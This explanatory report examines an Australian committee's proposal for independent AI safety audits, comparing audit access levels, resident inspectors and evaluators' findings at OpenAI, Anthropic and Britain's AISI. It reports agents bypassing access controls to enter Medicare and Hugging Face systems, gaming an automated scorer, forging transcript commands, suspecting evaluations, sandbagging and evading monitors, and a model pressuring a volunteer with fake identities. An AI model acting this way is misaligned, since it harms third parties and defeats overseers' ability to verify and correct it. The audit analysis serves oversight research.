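The markings show that the Prime Minister's office commented on the letter, but not that the committee changed anything as a result. AAP did not report which suggestions, if any, ended up in the final text. Comparing the two versions would settle that. A possible innocent explanation is that the committee wanted quick action and asked whether its advice was workable. Duniam's defence also carries some weight, because an opposition senator has little to gain from protecting a Labor prime minister's staff.

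Pocock's objection still holds even if the draft's wording did not change, because Albanese was the person receiving the advice. Committee members who know that his staff will read the draft may leave out what they expect them to dislike, and comparing drafts would not reveal the omission. Australian parliamentary committees normally keep their drafts confidential until they authorise publication, and the press report does not explain how this one reached the Prime Minister's office.

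It is hard to guess whether the office would have pushed for the audits or against them. Albanese had publicly scolded OpenAI two and a half weeks earlier, but his government also wanted American companies to train their models in Australia.

### Was the inquiry rushed, and whom did it hear?

People had complained about the short timetable before the letter came out, and the GetUp petition's author had asked Parliament to extend the deadline for submissions. The audit recommendation is open to a more specific criticism, because submissions closed ten days before Albanese announced the Medicare incident. Members of the public who met the deadline could not have written about the event the committee then used to justify its security proposals. The letter came 18 days after the announcement, before the rapid review had published anything.

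The committee was also still taking evidence when it released the letter, with hearings to come that week in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Walsh had said in print that the committee's questions to Kwon were too soft. Brookes reports that Walsh did not appear before the committee until 21 October, nine days after it had sent its advice on how to supervise Kwon's company.

Much of the reported testimony before the letter came from business. OpenAI and Anthropic appeared on 6 October. The Queenslander's *'Narrow' view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) reported that data centre firms and peak bodies (industry associations) were due on 9 October and planned to complain about misperceptions of their work. The committee had the written submissions by then, and over the whole inquiry it heard from a wider range of people, listed by Dynamic Business as industry, unions, researchers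 and everyday Australians. The early letter drew on less of that evidence than the final report did.

The committee had some reason to act quickly. OpenAI was still finding Australian cases in October, so waiting until the end of November to recommend a check on government databases would have been hard to justify. The committee also called its letter early advice and had a full report to come. It had less reason to rush the audit proposal, because the government could not have placed experts in foreign companies within a few weeks anyway.

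Another complaint was that the hearings gave the companies a platform. Darcie Newland, a policy officer on gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, wrote that members had given AI companies "free rein to advertise". Her piece appeared in The Point, an opinion site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank. The Queenslander had predicted the opposite before the 6 October session, telling readers that the companies could expect a "parliamentary pile-on". The hearing was more useful than Newland suggested, if only because Kwon admitted that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

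Newland's larger concern was that talk of future systems escaping human control was drawing attention away from what people already do with AI. Abusers turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images and send them to the victim's family or workplace. Offenders produce synthetic child sexual abuse material. AI systems reproduce discrimination in hiring, housing, finance and health care. According to Newland, the committee did not ask about these harms, although its terms of reference included deepfakes and consumer protection.

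She also found the government inconsistent. It argued that technology companies would not put safety ahead of profit by themselves, and was promising a digital duty of care that would cover AI chatbots. Yet when discussing AI investment, she wrote, policymakers asked what Australia had to do to attract the same kind of company.

Her criticism is relevant to the audits because neither press report defines a "safety finding". If the term covers only dangerous capabilities and runaway agents, an expert inside a company could see its image model create nude images of real women from their photographs and have no duty to report it. A broader definition would easily fix that. It would still not cover small operators who build abusive image tools from models that anyone can download, because they are not leading AI companies. For the victims of those tools, the duty of care and the criminal law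 would matter more than the audits.

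## How would an independent audit with system access work?

Accountants have audited company finances since the nineteenth century, but AI researchers are still working out how to audit safety. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wrote that audits of this kind did not yet exist, apart from a few early pilots.

Their lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Some of his co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and would probably do some of the auditing. Brundage and his co-authors know the practical problems well, but several of them would benefit if governments took their advice.

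### From scope to follow-up

Suppose an auditor must check whether a company keeps its internal AI agents out of computers they have no permission to use. The auditor and the company first agree on which risks, models and parts of the company the audit covers, and what standard it applies. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They count sexual images made without the subject's consent as misuse, so their audits would cover some of the abuse that Darcie Newland accused the committee of ignoring.

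If an audit's scope is too narrow, its report can be accurate but misleading. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company's public chatbot is well controlled without examining a less restricted model that the company uses internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

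Next, the two sides settle what the auditor may see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors already can.

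The auditor then runs tests. In this example, they could build a mock statistics website, put the figure an agent needs behind an access control, and record what the agent does when it is blocked. The auditor should choose the tests and write down in advance what counts as a failure. The company should not see the tests or train on them, because a model trained on them may pass without behaving differently elsewhere. The auditor also has to check that the model being tested is the one the company uses.

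Tests show what a model does in an exercise. To learn how the company handles real cases, the auditor reads agents' activity logs, incident reports, release approvals and minutes of meetings, and interviews staff. If company policy requires someone to review every security alert within a day, the auditor might pick fifty alerts, check when anyone opened them, and ask the staff on duty what happened to the late ones. Staff may also know about weaknesses that nobody has written down.

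The company receives the findings in draft so that it can correct factual errors, such as a planned exercise mistaken for a break-in. The final report should state what the auditor examined and left out, what they concluded and why, how confident they are, and what the company should fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

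Afterwards the company says which recommendations it will adopt, and the auditor later checks whether it has. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and to a government body if that fails. The committee's proposal, as Xinhua describes it, does not mention going to the board first, which could have saved time in the Medicare case.

### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

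An auditor with access only to the *public product* uses the same chatbot or agent as any customer. The auditor can test whether the product's safeguards stop, say, a request for malicious code, but cannot test unreleased models. When the product refuses a request, the auditor also cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

*Fuller access to outputs and settings* lets the auditor query several versions of a model, including unreleased ones, and turn the filters off. The auditor can then estimate the worst the model could do without its safeguards. The auditor may also see the probabilities of other possible words and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), which may show that an agent considered getting past a login page and decided against it. Researchers call this black-box or grey-box access, depending on how much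 of the model's working it reveals.

An auditor with access to *model internals*, or white-box access, can examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the numbers it computes as it handles a request). They can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail instead of trying inputs one by one. They can also train the model further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

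*Company logs, documents and staff* show what the company did and what its agents did in actual use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call part of this "outside-the-box" access, and list code, training data and internal test results. Auditors with white-box access to a model's weights may still not know which websites it visited on a given day, but they cannot test the model using documents alone.

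Casper and colleagues argued early on that testing outputs is not enough. A model can receive so many different inputs that an auditor will try only a tiny fraction, and may never find the unusual phrase that makes it misbehave. The auditor also can't study the filters separately from the model. A company that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

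*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents the case for black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. It points out that this access carries less risk than deeper access and works on any model, whatever its design. It also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That last argument has become weaker, since test results are a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its newer Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately do badly on tests and evade monitors built to catch this.

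Time also limits what an auditor can establish. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate part of access and note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if an evaluator finds something odd.

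### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so readers know how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | US$300,000–600,000 |
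| 2: moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, samples of logs, incident records and interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | US$1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million US dollars a year |
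| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million US dollars a year |

The lower two levels mainly catch mistakes, and the upper two are meant to catch lies as well. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

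The committee's proposal looks most like level 3, because its experts would stay in the company. But if they could see only what the company chose to show them, they would provide less assurance than a good level 2 audit.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a form of deep inspection that doesn't have to wait for new technology. The United States and China would put human inspectors with broad access inside AI companies to check that neither country breaks an agreed slowdown. This is plausible for large training runs, which occupy whole data centres and many staff. One agent misusing one website for an hour is much easier to overlook, so inspectors would need good logs and software to search them.

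### Periodic visits or a permanent presence?

A periodic audit is cheaper than a continuous one, and a team that visits several companies can compare them. The auditors also have less time to become friends with the staff they audit. But AI companies change their models and monitoring constantly, so a finding from March may be wrong by June. Unannounced visits would keep the company from preparing, but their findings could go out of date just as quickly.

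In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They would accept repeated visits until a continuous presence is feasible. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check management and safety culture once or twice a year and technical decisions after each major release or incident, with continuous automated checks for settings that may change overnight.

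Before the committee wrote its letter, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, according to a September paper by Charnock and colleagues. Both commitments were voluntary, and neither included reporting to Australia.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for keeping auditors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as its employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch repairs and tests, and read the operators' records. Specialists also visit to examine particular systems. The commission recovers most of its costs through fees charged to the industry.

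The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest ones. Many examiners have worked from offices inside the banks. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They review loans and accounts, and assess whether managers understand the risks they are taking.

Both kinds of inspector regularly find faults, most of them minor. It is hard to know how many disasters they have prevented, but their failures are better documented. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage grew. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not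 made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI auditor could likewise fail to look in the right place, or report a problem that nobody makes the company fix.

Inspectors can also come to see things as the company does. They eat lunch with its staff, rely on them for explanations and may want to work there later. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. The usual remedies are to move inspectors between sites and restrict where they can work next. For instance, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

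Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside American AI companies. He accepts that they could become too friendly with the companies. He thinks this danger is greater while the arrangement is voluntary, because a company may not invite back an evaluator who causes trouble. He thinks a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher, but he still expects them to have blind spots and says the government would have to oversee them.

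Leicht would send in specialist organisations rather than government employees. He argues that they have more of the necessary skill and that company staff already trust them. If officials joined a safety team's online discussion, he writes, "the channel would go quiet". He also considers it too intrusive for a government to put its own people in private companies. Australia's committee wanted the government to place the experts, but the government could do that by appointing a specialist organisation under a contract that makes the duty to report clear. Trust from company staff helps inspectors gather information, but it is also how they become too close to the company they are inspecting.

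### Would an auditor have caught the Medicare incident?

The table applies each level of access to the events of 2026. It assumes a competent auditor with a duty to report to Australia.

| Access | Would the auditor have seen the entry? | Earliest likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | No, because the model was experimental and internal | None |
| Fuller access to outputs and settings | No, but tests of the experimental model might have shown that it gets around access controls | Before 19 June, about the model's behaviour |
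| Model internals | No, but the auditor could have studied why the model behaved this way | Before 19 June, about the model's behaviour |
| Logs, documents and staff, periodic audit | Only if the audit came after the entry and the auditor searched the right logs | The first audit after 19 June |
| Logs, documents and staff, resident expert | Possibly at once; very probably when OpenAI recorded the incident | 19 June at best; otherwise about 12 August |

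Tests could have helped only if OpenAI had given the auditor that experimental model before June. Even a worrying result would have been only a general warning that the model might enter a website, with no indication that Medicare would be involved.

Access to the logs would not have guaranteed that an auditor found the break-ins either. OpenAI later searched billions of past runs. If 1,000 out of one billion runs had involved a break-in, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor would have needed software to pick out suspicious runs, such as those in which an agent sent commands to an outside website that had just refused it.

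An auditor's best chance of preventing the incident was to ask which internal agents could reach the open internet and who was monitoring them. The auditor could have asked this in May without reading any logs, and could have recommended the block on live internet access that OpenAI has since introduced.

A resident expert might have seen an alert the same day, since the entry took place during office hours, in the late morning of 18 June in California. That depends on whether a monitor was checking that run, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that, by the company's account, less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But one of its main monitors was not running on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

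The case for a resident expert is stronger from 12 August, because OpenAI's security team had certainly recorded the incident by then. An expert who read the incident records every day could have warned the Australian government about four weeks before OpenAI did.

### Objections and replies

An old objection to auditing is that companies often choose and pay their own auditors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recalls that the American energy company Enron paid its auditor millions, the auditor signed its accounts, and both firms collapsed. It concludes that "whoever pays the checker owns the checker". Similarly, the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure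 from management.

An auditor's pay should at least not depend on the result, and no auditor should rely on one client for most of its income. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, by a fund that a regulator manages, or through an industry levy. They don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well they work. The nuclear arrangement, in which the industry pays but the regulator chooses the inspector, seems a sensible starting point for Australia. It would not remove every pressure, because a nonprofit that takes no money from a company may still soften its criticism to get early access to the next model. Access should therefore be a legal right if possible.

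Companies also worry about leaks, and an auditor who works at several of them could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Most of these risks are manageable. Auditors can use company computers in a locked room, with read-only access and a record of every file they open, much as European Central Bank inspectors do. Working on site is in some ways safer than working remotely, because the company does not have to send login details or sensitive files over the internet. Companies have less control over what an auditor remembers, but they already run that risk with employees, who may be free to join a competitor.

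The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. Tech Policy Press points out that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist safety evaluators outside those companies probably numbered only a few hundred. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. A Fortune article (2026) argued that mandatory checks would create a market and attract engineers, auditors and insurers. Product-testing laboratories grew this way, but a law cannot produce experienced auditors in a few months. If governments demand too many audits too soon, the audits will be rushed. Australia could start by auditing the three or four companies that matter most, and use university researchers for particular tests.

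It is also unclear what standards auditors should apply. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but AI companies have mostly written their own safety policies, so a company audited only against its own policy could pass by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also audit companies against laws and good industry practice, and create a body to set standards and inspect the auditors, as the United States did for financial auditing after Enron. Some foreign laws now supply part of a standard. Until there is a complete one, auditors have reason to be cautious about giving an overall verdict on safety, but they can already check for clear failures, such as an agent entering a government server without permission.

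Audits cost money and take up the time of engineers who could be fixing problems. At the estimated price, a level 1 audit would cost about as much as one day of OpenAI's search for past incidents, but estimates can be too low. When METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, a planned two days on site became six, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about US$400,000. Delay is easier to limit because auditors can test a model while its training continues. Incidents also cause delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had slowed its model development. Audits would burden a start-up more, which is a good reason to limit the duty to frontier AI companies.

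Finally, a favourable audit may make people less careful. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. AI tests can mislead in the same way. Charnock and colleagues mention an Anthropic model, trained to seek rewards, that readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in the model.

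A careful auditor would reduce this danger by stating in the report what they did not examine and when the conclusions expire. "We found no evidence of this behaviour in three weeks of tests" is a much weaker statement than "the model is safe", but a minister or journalist may well restate the first as the second. A resident expert's lack of findings could be misread in the same way, so anyone reassured by it should first ask which agents the expert could watch.

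## What have outside evaluators found when AI companies let them in?

In 2026, several frontier AI companies chose to give outside evaluators access to their unreleased models, internal records or staff. The evaluators found problems that the companies had missed or played down, which supports the committee's call for independent audits. But the companies mostly decided what the evaluators could examine and publish.

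METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of this work. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, as part of the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI let METR in again after a much larger incident in July.

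### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face's real servers and ran their own code there. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

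Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

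Wijk and colleagues inferred the motive for attacking Hugging Face from the agents' written reasoning. Many agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken in the specified way. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the right answers. But they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. This seems to have been the main reason for the attack, more than stealing answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool.

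The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. This resembles the Medicare incident, in which an agent bypassed an access control to complete a harmless assignment. The Hugging Face agents did more damage partly because they could share what they found.

The investigators could not read all the evidence themselves because a single transcript was often as long as a shelf of books. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, to search the records and pick out passages for them to check. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

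Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, they had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. An auditor who relies on a company's logs therefore needs to know whether the agents could have altered them.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was much too small a set. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. That estimate is a much better basis for trust than OpenAI's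 assurance that the data was complete.

The investigators also could not question or test the experimental model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. They also omitted the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI described at a security conference on 5 August, before the investigation ended. The narrow scope is understandable given that the investigation was planned to last two days, but it is harder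 to defend now that the investigation has lasted six and become the main outside account of the incident.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the safeguards in a separate exercise, and found vulnerabilities in the system that had monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

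OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, though they used OpenAI's model for free. They admitted in a footnote that they had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission supports Anton Leicht's worry about voluntary arrangements.

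### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's work at Anthropic concerned AI systems' growing role in the research that produces their successors. As that role grows, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

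A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI. In November METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

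The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

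These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier work. The newest models also score so highly on many tests that further improvement is hard to measure. Anthropic's research has very probably sped up, but the public data alone would not establish that it has doubled.

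METR had better data but could not publish much of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods have improved, details of what might slow its research, and forecasts.

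Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could copy a training method from a detailed enough description. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He wants the United States Congress to demand the full report. Anthropic's concern about competitors would be a weak reason to refuse if Congress kept the material secret, since Congress does not build AI models.

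Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic also withdrew part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was meant to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have been useful to governments, because a company can exaggerate its commitment to safety more easily than the computing power it devotes to it.

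One team member also had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a sensible response, and the problem is likely to recur with resident experts.

### What Anthropic had told the public

The most useful result of METR's access may have been a comparison between the risk report Anthropic published in August and the private version, which METR read later. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

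METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, which an outsider with only the public report could not have found. The public wording, "less than two", was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to Anthropic's own warning threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

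Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's view. In early November, it wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on expected progress. METR's work may have contributed to the change, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access again, though the terms varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report in October. The reviewers worked only from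 the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, but the public might not have heard about the review if it had gone badly.

### Britain's tests on a simulated company network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, mainly tests what models can do. In some tests, a model tries to take over a simulated computer network called a cyber range. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's smaller, weakly defended range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported.

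By December the institute had a much harder range, a hardened network whose builders had not deliberately planted a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run, doing original security research to find a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was US$168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

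The conditions favoured the models in other ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it, so the result does not show that an ordinary customer could take over a well-defended company for US$168.

A test with the safeguards off is a reasonable guide to what a company's internal agents could do in an incident like the one at Medicare, where the agent also lacked the usual safeguards.

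AISI judged that its result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

The AI security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but fell far short of a perfect score.

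| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network, completed runs | No successes | All succeeded |
| Irregular, attacks on real software and hardware: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, the same: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, the same: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, the same: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular, multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Both evaluators found a sharp rise in ability from one model to the next. But a minister might conclude from AISI's result alone that no network is safe, or from the elite challenges alone that there is little to fear. A government that wants to know how urgent the problem is should therefore commission more than one kind of test.

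Testing also carries risks. In another AISI evaluation, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage, according to AISI. Bot Mutiny reports that in a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer to accept malicious code. If Australia requires AI companies to report incidents, it should require the same of the auditors who test their models.

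### What happens when a model suspects a test?

In December, AISI also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave. For example, an evaluator might give an agent a task that it can finish only by ignoring an access control, and see whether it stops.

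A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. The auditor could normally say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, the remaining 40 alone would only show that the rate is below about 7%, at the same level of confidence.

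This calculation is pessimistic. A model may raise the possibility of a test without being sure of it, and may behave the same way in either case. It might also raise that possibility during much of its real work, which would make its behaviour in tests a better guide to its ordinary behaviour. An auditor could check this by comparing tests with logs of ordinary use. But a model may also respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them, so the remaining 40 runs might be affected too.

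Bad results are more informative than good ones when a model may suspect it is being tested. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, whereas one that fails may lack the ability or may be holding back. Similarly, if an agent breaks a rule when it has reason to think somebody is watching, the possibility that it knew it was being tested is not very reassuring.

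The Hugging Face agents worked hard to satisfy a check that did not exist, which shows that a model's assumptions about how people will judge it can affect what it does. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not seem to be targeting human readers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions, but it is bad news for anyone who relies on automated scoring.

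AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of research that included 25 expert interviews, describes three parts of oversight: audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens audits before release. It also strengthens the case for letting auditors read the records of agents doing real work, where a break-in is real even if the agent thought it was an exercise.

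### Can staff speak freely to evaluators?

Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for and what those records mean. On 9 October, three days after its executives appeared before the Australian committee, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers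 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share something without permission. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling where sensitive files go, and the dismissals do not prove that the company punishes staff for raising safety concerns.

The dismissals may still make staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. An engineer who has read about Korbak may not know which rule Korbak is supposed to have broken, and may decide to say less. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. An evaluator would struggle to measure this, since people who have decided to keep quiet rarely say so. METR conducted its interviews for the Hugging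 Face investigation before the dismissals, so they cannot show whether OpenAI staff are as forthcoming now.

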